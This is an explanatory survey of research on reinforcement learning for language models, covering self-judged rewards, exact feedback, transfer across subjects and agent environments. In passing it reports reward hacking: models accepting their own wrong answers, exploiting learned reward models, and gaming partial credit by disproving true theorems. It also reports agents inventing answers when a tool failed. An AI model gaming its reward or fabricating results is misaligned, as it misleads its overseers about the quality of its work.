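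A model may do better by checking its answers than by counting them. In Countdown, the puzzle of reaching a target number by arithmetic, checking an answer only requires working out the sum. He et al. rewarded two small models according to their own judgments of their answers. Around the 200th update, the judgments became less accurate as the model found wrong answers that it accepted, but they then recovered, and the share of answers that were actually correct kept rising. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions went from just above 60% correct to over 80%. Countdown is an unusually favourable case, though, because judging an answer is so much easier than finding one.

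### A model that sets its own problems

Self-play removes the need for people to write the problems. One copy of the model, or the same model in another role, proposes problems for the model to solve. R-Zero, a 2025 method, rewards the proposer for problems on which the solver's confidence in its answer is about 50%, so the problems get harder as the solver improves. But the solver's reward still comes from a majority vote, which can go wrong in the same way as other majority votes.

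Absolute Zero, also from 2025, uses a code executor, a program that runs other programs. The model might write a short function and choose an input, and the executor runs the function to find the output. The model then has to predict that output by reasoning. No person wrote the problem or its answer, which is why the name refers to zero data. Even so, He and colleagues class the reward as external, because the executor's output doesn't depend on the model's predictions. If the function returns 12 and all the model's attempts predict 15, none of them gets a reward.

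The executor, which people built to follow the rules of the programming language, shows what a program does but not what it is for. It would show that the averaging function from the start of this report crashes on an empty list, but not whether the user would prefer an error message, a zero or a blank. Someone has to specify that in a test or in the request. The same approach works wherever a mechanical procedure can check whether an answer is correct, as a proof checker does in mathematics. It helps much less with essays or advice, where the usual substitute is a learned reward model.

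### Is exact feedback enough?

Even a perfect outside check only shows the model what is wrong. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can act on that information. In the study, 19 models were asked to write short texts that met precise requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text still missed. For length, it gave the current count, the target, and how many words to add or remove. Each model could revise up to eight times.

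There were three kinds of task, with 480 tasks of each kind. The first required an exact length and certain words or phrases. The second required particular words, sometimes in particular places. The third required a set number of sentences and also forbade certain words or limited sentence length. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model met every requirement in a single draft.

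| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Exact feedback was practically enough for the two best models, but not for the weaker ones. Size alone doesn't explain their failures, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better on length than a Qwen model four times as large. Better first drafts don't explain Llama's advantage either, because when Jiang and colleagues gave Llama and three other small models the same drafts to revise, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 points higher than the others'.

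Some models responded to the feedback in oddly consistent ways. In a separate test with single revisions, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Many models also repeated earlier drafts. Depending on the kind of task, between 79% and 90% of the failed attempts included a draft identical, character for character, to an earlier one.

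Jiang and colleagues suspected that the earlier drafts in the conversation encouraged this repetition, so they deleted those drafts for two small models that had got stuck on length tasks. The models became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to write something new on the next try. But most of the new drafts were also wrong, so the final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%.

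The experiment tested revision with fixed weights, so it doesn't show whether RL on such feedback would have taught the weaker models to use it. The results may explain why SDPO works better on models that are already good at using feedback.

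## Does training in one subject help in others?

Most RL on language models uses mathematics and code because a program can check the results, for example by checking a sum or running a test suite. But people also ask models to explain contracts or write letters, and how much the training helps with those tasks depends on how well it transfers from mathematics and code.

### What mathematics training did to other abilities

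Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured transfer in more than 20 open models that had trained to reason about mathematics. They used twelve benchmarks: four in mathematics, four that need other kinds of reasoning, and four that need little reasoning. Their Transferability Index compares relative gains:

relative gain = (new score − base model's score) ÷ base model's score

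index = mean relative gain in a group ÷ mean relative gain in mathematics × 100

An index of 50 means the model improved half as much in that group as in mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse.

On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3 to −166. Five of the six RL models had a positive one, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8. The SFT models did better on other kinds of reasoning, where eight of the nine had a positive index.

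These models started from different base models and used different data. For a cleaner comparison, Huan and colleagues trained one small open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used reasoning written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. For RL, they used GRPO with an answer key. The table shows scores in per cent.

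| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
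| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, while SFT lowered them on six. Huan and colleagues think this is because RL changes the model less. When they asked for a resignation email, 14 of the RL model's tokens had a different rank in the base model's predictions, compared with 158 of an SFT model's. Many of those 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematics solution.

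The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. A low starting score makes the relative gain much larger, as on ACPBench, where RL raised the model's score from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the RL model's index on other reasoning would be about 15 instead of about 80.

Some of the low scores also look like problems with answer format. HaluEval questions require a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped giving answers the scoring program can read, which is a real fault but not the same as losing the ability to spot false claims.

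### Is RL really what makes the difference?

These results fit the claim in another 2025 paper that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", but later work has disputed it. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), ordinary SFT can match or beat RL if the training data are suitable. A 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, lists findings on both sides.

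One objection is that earlier SFT runs were too short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues, who had stopped after one and a half passes. After eight passes, scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on code, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following. Several scores fell early in training and recovered later, so a short run can end at a low point. The longer training also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

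The HaluEval score also rose, from 54.7% to 72.8%. Huan and colleagues measured 2.3%. The extra passes don't explain this gap, since one of the single-pass runs by Ren and colleagues scored 75.2%. The two teams probably prompted the model or read its answers differently.

Another objection is that RL may transfer better than SFT because it trains on more data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, an RL method, which raised its average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, but GRPO had learned from eight attempts at each problem, including wrong ones. When the researchers gave SFT as many attempts as RL, about 138,000, it transferred about as well. With a mixture of attempts from two models, it did better than RL.

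That mixture still required running RL first, because 90% of its attempts came from the RL-trained model.

Some of the 10-point gain from RL probably also comes from learning to answer in the right format. The untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 10%, and the RL model scored 45.7%. MMLU-Pro and two other tests with low starting scores account for about 8 of the 10 points. Some SFT models scored only about 1% on MMLU-Pro, so they presumably had the same trouble with format, or worse.

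RL's advantage over SFT therefore depends on how long the SFT runs, what data it uses and how answers are extracted from the model's output. Still, training on mathematics with RL did not lower average scores in other areas in either controlled experiment, though nobody had chosen the training solutions for their variety.

### Training on four subjects, one at a time

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems in each. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles covered 36 types of task. The table shows how many percentage points the score on each subject's test changed during training with GRPO.

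| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves problems improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on those subjects. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's training before RL included a lot of mathematics, so any reasoning practice could help the model use what it had learned, but few puzzles of these kinds. They didn't test this explanation.

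The starting scores suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gains. The model began at about 40% on MATH-500, but another team, whose experiment comes later in this section, measured 71.6% for the same untrained model. On GPQA, it rose from about 10% to 19.6% after training on mathematics, but guessing among the four options would score 25%. Much of the apparent gain in science could have come from learning to finish an answer and state it in the expected form, which practice in any of the four subjects would teach.

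The order of training mattered too. Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly above the 82.8% and 38.3% from training on each subject alone. The reverse order gave 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science. When Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics, science and logic in turn, the average score ranged from 56.3% to 70.0% depending on the order, while mixing all three from the start gave 71.9%. These results come from a single model with 4 billion weights, so the best order may differ for other models.

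### Mathematics as the best source and the hardest target

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found almost the opposite pattern. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and writing SQL database queries. Training on mathematics helped the other subjects most, improving all three, but mathematics itself benefited least from training on other subjects. The worst result came from training on SQL, which lowered the mathematics score by 4.0 points.

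Their figures are not ordinary scores. Each is a guaranteed minimum, a level that the model's true accuracy exceeds with 95% confidence. For a subject outside the training data, the formula is

minimum = measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of test problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts 2.4 points. In measured accuracy, the loss from SQL training was therefore only about 1.6 points. At least one other source raised mathematics, by a guaranteed 4.1 points.

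The guarantee for new problems in the training subject also depends on how compactly one can write down what the model learned. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with ordinary RL, then trained a copy to imitate it while changing only 3,984 numbers, which they rounded heavily. The changes for mathematics fit into 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. This is far too small to store the answers to the 456,285 training problems, so the copy must have learned something that applies to new ones. Depending on the subject, the copy kept 84% to 97% of the original model's accuracy.

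The 2.4-point deduction can't explain why one team saw gains of 18 to 24 points in mathematics from training in other subjects and the other saw gains near zero. The models, subjects and problems all differed, and the later study's problems ranged up to olympiad level. Format may matter as much, because Yang and colleagues' model had plenty of room to improve just by presenting its answers properly.

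Answer format may also help explain why mathematics looked like such a good subject to train on. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, training on mathematics helped general knowledge most, by at least 25.9 points, and the scoring program expected the final answer in the same kind of box for both subjects. SQL answers needed special tags and up to five rounds of database queries, and the guaranteed minimum for SQL stayed below 13% after training on any other subject.

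Some evidence suggests that training on mathematics transfers better than training on code. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models learned to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics also helped them choose between programs, but training on code helped little with mathematics. The paper attributes the smaller gains from code training partly to unit tests, which can pass a faulty program and so give a noisier reward than an answer key.

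### Does the reward matter more than the subject?

All the RL described so far in this section used an automatic check. For open-ended requests, developers usually use a learned reward model instead. The two approaches are hard to compare because they normally differ in prompts as well as rewards.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the prompts and the type of reward separately. It used 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and everyday chat requests. A verifier rewarded correct final answers, while a reward model scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer. The chat requests had no correct answers, so only the reward model could score them.

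The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base in per cent. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response to one from a version of GPT-4.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No RL | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
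| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics scores improved by 6 to 8 points regardless of the prompts and reward used. Training on chat prompts worked almost as well as training on competition problems, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. On the harder AIME problems, the model trained with the verifier scored 14.3%, slightly above the 11.7% for chat training.

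The researchers also checked whether the gains in mathematics came only from better formatting. Answers with sound reasoning but the wrong format fell from 1.8% of responses before RL to under 1% after, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. These results support Yang and colleagues' finding that training in other subjects helps with mathematics, but suggest that the true benefit on this base model is closer to 7 points than to 20.

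The coding gains are harder to interpret. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the model trained with a verifier scored 7.3% on HumanEval, far below its starting score, and after five passes it scored 81.1%. Yin and colleagues say that the early scores mostly show how quickly each model learns the response format. They analysed errors on MATH-500 but not in coding, so much of the final gain could also come from learning the format.

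Open-ended writing depended much more on the reward and the prompts. The verifier produced large gains in a model that had never learned to act as an assistant, but it added little to one that already had. It raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8% to about 23% and left its Arena-Hard score roughly unchanged. The reward model with chat prompts raised those scores to 35.1% and 45.9%.

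Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model can improve a language model's mathematics without access to the answers because it has learned to recognise some signs of correct reasoning, which is plausible. Chat training also raised Llama's MATH-500 score by 3.6 points, so the effect is not limited to Qwen models. But each run had only 60 rounds of 1,024 attempts, too short to test whether the language model would learn to exploit the reward model, as DeepSeek's researchers had seen in long runs.

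The open-ended scores have a related weakness. Both the training reward and the test scores come from models that predict preferences, and no people rated the responses. When a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared three of the models on AlpacaEval 2, the ranking stayed the same, with chat training first. But its lead over mathematics training with a verifier shrank from 31 points to 13 (21.9% against 8.9%).

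Developers can train a model on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 83.2% on MATH-500, the best of the runs at that size, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. It scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2, lower than with chat training alone.

### Learning to disprove theorems

Transfer can also happen within a subject. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to disprove false theorems, which were made by removing a condition from true ones. For instance, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the statement is false, and 2 is a counterexample. A short program for each theorem checked whether the model's proposed counterexample met the remaining conditions and made the conclusion false.

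Qwen3-4B first trained by SFT on 1,000 examples and then by GRPO on 3,506 false theorems. Its success at finding counterexamples rose from 30% to 35% after SFT and to 50% after RL in the main run. It also improved on ordinary mathematics, although neither stage included problems from those benchmarks:

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 |
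| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83 | 82 | 88 |

Of the 52 points gained on MATH-500, 42 came with SFT, and Zouak and colleagues attribute the low starting score largely to answers in the wrong format. GSM8K is better evidence because the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly there. SFT didn't help, and RL added 5 points over the untrained model.

SFT also hurt performance within mathematics. Every example in its training data was a false theorem, and afterwards the model recognised none of 347 true theorems as true when given the usual training prompt, down from 27%. RL raised this to 66% on average when the reward depended on breaking the conclusion. The average was only 33% when the model also received partial credit for meeting the other conditions. With partial credit, proposing any well-formed object scored higher than saying that no counterexample existed, so the model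 kept trying to disprove true theorems. Without it, a wrong counterexample scored no higher than saying there was none. Both rewards produced about the same success on false theorems, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

### The evidence side by side

The table lists RL results from these studies, all on small open models. Larger changes tend to appear on tests where the model struggled with the answer format before RL.

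| Trained on | Tested on | Model size (weights) | Change in points | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Code (LiveCodeBench) | 14 billion | +10.9 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Instruction following | 14 billion | +0.8 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Twelve reasoning tests | 7 billion | +10.0 | Hou and colleagues |
| Logic | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 4 billion | +24.2 | Yang and colleagues |
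| Mathematics | Logic | 4 billion | +9.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | 4 billion | +3.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | General knowledge | 4 billion | at least +25.9 | Zhu and colleagues |
| SQL | Mathematics | 4 billion | at worst −4.0 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Chat, with a reward model | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 4 billion | +7.6 | Yin and colleagues |
| Mathematics, with a verifier | Open-ended writing (AlpacaEval 2) | 3 billion | +2.5 | Yin and colleagues |
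| Counterexamples (SFT, then RL) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4 billion | +5 | Zouak and colleagues |

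## Does training in one environment help an agent in others?

An agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of turns. The environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a website, a set of software tools or a game.

Environments differ in the background knowledge they require, what the agent observes, and which actions it may take. An online shop returns long pages of product listings, and the agent can search or click. ALFWorld, the text-based household from the reflector experiment, accepts commands such as "open" and "heat", and responds to every invalid one with "Nothing happens." An agent that moves from the shop to the house must adapt to all of these changes at once.

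Some changes to an agent's tools hurt its performance much more than others. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to use tools for map searches and calculations, then altered the tools. After RL, the agent coped well with results in a new format, and it handled unfamiliar tool names better than an SFT agent did. But its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other, and it often followed the old order even though the instructions gave the new one.

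The agent also had trouble when a tool it needed failed permanently. It usually recognised the failure but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because every training problem had a solution, so the agent was never rewarded for declining to answer.

### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft; BabyAI, a grid world where it finds and moves objects; and ALFWorld. The table shows the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

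| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
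| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The 7B model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. Of the 7B model's 20 scores in the other environments, 15 rose.

Much of the 3.4-point average gain comes from BabyAI, where training in other environments raised scores by 10.6 points. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, so an agent that hasn't trained there has less to work out. Without BabyAI, the average gain is below 2 points. Scores barely changed on SearchQA and fell slightly on ALFWorld.

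The largest transfer gain was 18.5 points, on WebShop after training on SearchQA. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got many irrelevant products, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the key details. Training on WebShop added only 2.1 points on SearchQA.

Training on BabyAI cut one model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions, which their version of WebShop doesn't provide. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

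The trained agents were also poor at checking their work. Xi and colleagues had another language model sort the failures by cause, and in every environment it attributed more than 10% to overconfident agents not verifying their answers. In WebShop, losing track of past actions accounted for 21.9% of failures among agents trained elsewhere, compared with 4.3% among agents trained in WebShop.

### Harder tasks and additional environments

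Transfer was much stronger between tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on the hard tasks themselves. In ALFWorld, training on easy tasks raised the 3B model's score on hard ones from 8 to 82. Both models gained least on SearchQA, about 10 points each.

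The researchers also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, trying all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the model's score in the first by only 2 points on average. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. In the paper's table, 15 of the 20 scores in the second environment are slightly lower than those from training there alone, although the paper describes them as matching or exceeding those scores.

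Training in a second environment hardly improved transfer. The model's average gain in the three environments it had not seen was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one. The order of training mattered for some pairs of environments. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0.

Training on all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing their tasks from the start, though the model forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA in long sequences. Mixing gave consistently good results across the five, but it left no unseen environment for testing transfer. *LatentGym* (2026) tests transfer using games such as Hangman and number guessing. Qwen3-8B was trained on three of four environments and tested on the fourth, with each environment held out in turn. On average, it earned 14% more reward than the untrained model.

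### When scores elsewhere fall

Liu and colleagues, at Meta, found losses in other environments instead of small gains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, with GRPO in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or SciWorld, a text-based science lab simulation. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. They therefore prepared two starting models. One was trained with 20 rounds of RL on WebShop. The other was trained with SFT, mostly on expert demonstrations in SciWorld, plus some of the first model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

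Training the SFT model in any one environment lowered its success rate in each of the other three. The table shows these changes in percentage points, along with two properties that Liu and colleagues think help predict them.

| Trained on | Average observation (characters) | Average attempt (steps) | Change in training environment | Average change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
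| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The first property, state information richness, is how much information the agent must read to find what matters. The researchers measured it by the length of the text describing each situation. The second, planning complexity, is how hard it is to plan a long series of actions. The researchers measured it by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

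Sokoban combines detailed observations with a need to plan. The agent reads the coordinates of every wall, the box and the target, and it can push the box but not pull it back. ALFWorld is more realistic, and its household tasks resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks, but its observations are only half as long as Sokoban's. Training on Sokoban lowered the model's success rate on SciWorld from 18.0% to 13.0%, while training on ALFWorld lowered it to 10.0%.

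Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish that these two properties are the cause. Training on ALFWorld also produced the largest gain in its own environment, so it may have done more harm elsewhere because the model learned more from it. To check this, the researchers doubled the Sokoban training, which raised the gain on Sokoban to 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost after ALFWorld training. But the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, which eliminated Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld on that test.

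Other evidence also suggests that training environments don't need to be realistic. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds, where simple rules generate every article and no fact is true of the real world. The agents improved at real search questions that require combining several facts. The number of facts they had to combine in training mattered more than other kinds of complexity, which fits the idea that planning matters.

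### Irrelevant detail, reasoning and earlier training

Liu and colleagues tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent read during training. In ALFWorld, the agent might read about a rusty pan it didn't need. In WebShop it saw advertisements, and in Sokoban it read about objects outside the grid, such as a leaking pipe. The tasks and rewards stayed the same.

Across both starting models, the extra text raised 11 of 15 scores in other environments, with an average change of +2.8 points and little loss in the training environment. For example, after WebShop training, the SFT model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld with the extra text and 17.0% without it. However, 14 of the 15 scores were still lower than before RL, so the extra text mostly made the drop from RL smaller.

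This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it may not support the explanation that short observations were the problem. The extra text helped WebShop most with the SFT model and Sokoban most with the other model, although both environments already had long observations. If that explanation were right, ALFWorld should have benefited most. The extra text may instead help by teaching the agent to ignore distractions.

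Lv and colleagues had a similar idea for SFT. They altered some of the training examples by renaming tools, inserting unexpected results or making the task impossible. The model then declined 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. When they used only one kind of alteration, the model improved mainly at handling related ones. For instance, practice with unexpected results hardly taught it to decline impossible tasks.

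Writing out reasoning before each action also helped Llama in unfamiliar environments. After RL on ALFWorld, the SFT model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Training on Sokoban without reasoning produced a larger gain on Sokoban, 60.7 points instead of 35.7, but lower scores in all three other environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that acts without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only where it trained. They turned reasoning off during both training and testing, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

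The earlier SFT protected abilities it had covered. After RL on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without SFT, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with it. The SFT model lost more on Sokoban, which wasn't among the SFT examples. Its Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% after RL on WebShop, while the other model's score barely changed.

### Why one study found gains and the other losses

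Both studies include WebShop and ALFWorld, and both found that training on WebShop lowered ALFWorld scores, for Qwen2.5-7B and for both Llama starting models. Training on ALFWorld raised Qwen's WebShop score by 5.7 points but lowered Llama's by 7.8 points with SFT and 19.2 points without it.

Part of the difference comes from the starting models. Llama had only just learned to use WebShop and could forget that training, while Xi and colleagues started from models without this preparation. But forgetting recent training can't explain every loss. Llama without SFT had no earlier RL on ALFWorld to forget, yet its ALFWorld score fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after WebShop training.

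The choice of tests matters too. Qwen's average gain depended heavily on BabyAI, which Liu and colleagues didn't use.

The base model may also affect whether transfer is positive or negative. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that RL on the same mathematics data moved Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Neither agent study tested the other's models or full set of environments, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

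### Larger models and many environments

These experiments used small models and very few environments. Developers of larger models now train on many kinds of tasks at once. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RL stage covering office work, programming, search, mathematics, chat and more. Nvidia also varied the software through which the model acts so that the model wouldn't depend on one version.

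Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, measured transfer in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights. They trained it on 363 office tasks in 27 categories, using spreadsheets, calendars, files, web browsers and command-line tools. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. The table shows success rates as percentages.

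| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tasks of the training kind | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (using many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 (function calling) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The model's scores on the five outside tests, including SWE-Bench Pro, rose by an average of 5.4 points, even though the training contained no software engineering. The model also checked its work more often. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although the reward did not specifically encourage testing.

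The gain on Toolathlon is weaker evidence of transfer, because the training reused some of that benchmark's tools. The study also consisted of a single run. That run began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so RL's share of the gains is unknown. Further passes through the same 363 tasks eventually made the model worse. Mehta and colleagues suggest that more varied tasks would help more than repetition.

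*Rufus-Air* (2026) measures RL's contribution more clearly because it compares the model immediately before and after an RL stage. It reports that training on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic tool environments raised scores by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, an outside test of tool use, and by 9.8 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench.

In *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a small model's average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978. Most of the gain came with the first 500 environments. Half of the total gain came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The starting score is that of plain Qwen3-8B, so the total gain also includes the effect of SFT on a stronger model's attempts.

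Training in more environments doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) added environments from a pool of 200 without increasing the total computation, and performance sometimes fell. When environments were described in text, a model trained on a mixture scored only slightly lower on average than separate models each specialised in one environment (69.5 against 70.4). With images of the same environments, the gap was larger (43.2 against 48.4). Training on 30 environments, chosen to cover different skills without conflicting, worked better than training on all 200.

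For command-line agents as well, the quality of training environments can matter more than their number. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a method that discards poor environments and improves the checks that score the agent's work. Agents trained this way, on fewer than 30% of the environments in an existing collection, did better on tasks outside the collection.

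## Why do the gains often stay narrow?

Some agents improved on outside tests after training in many environments, but small models more often gained a lot on the tasks they practised and little elsewhere. Researchers have offered several compatible explanations. RL may mostly bring out what the base model could already do. Part of the measured gain may come from answer format, or from test questions the model had already seen. RL can also make a model's attempts too similar, and it can only train on work that someone can score.

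### Could the base model already solve the problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

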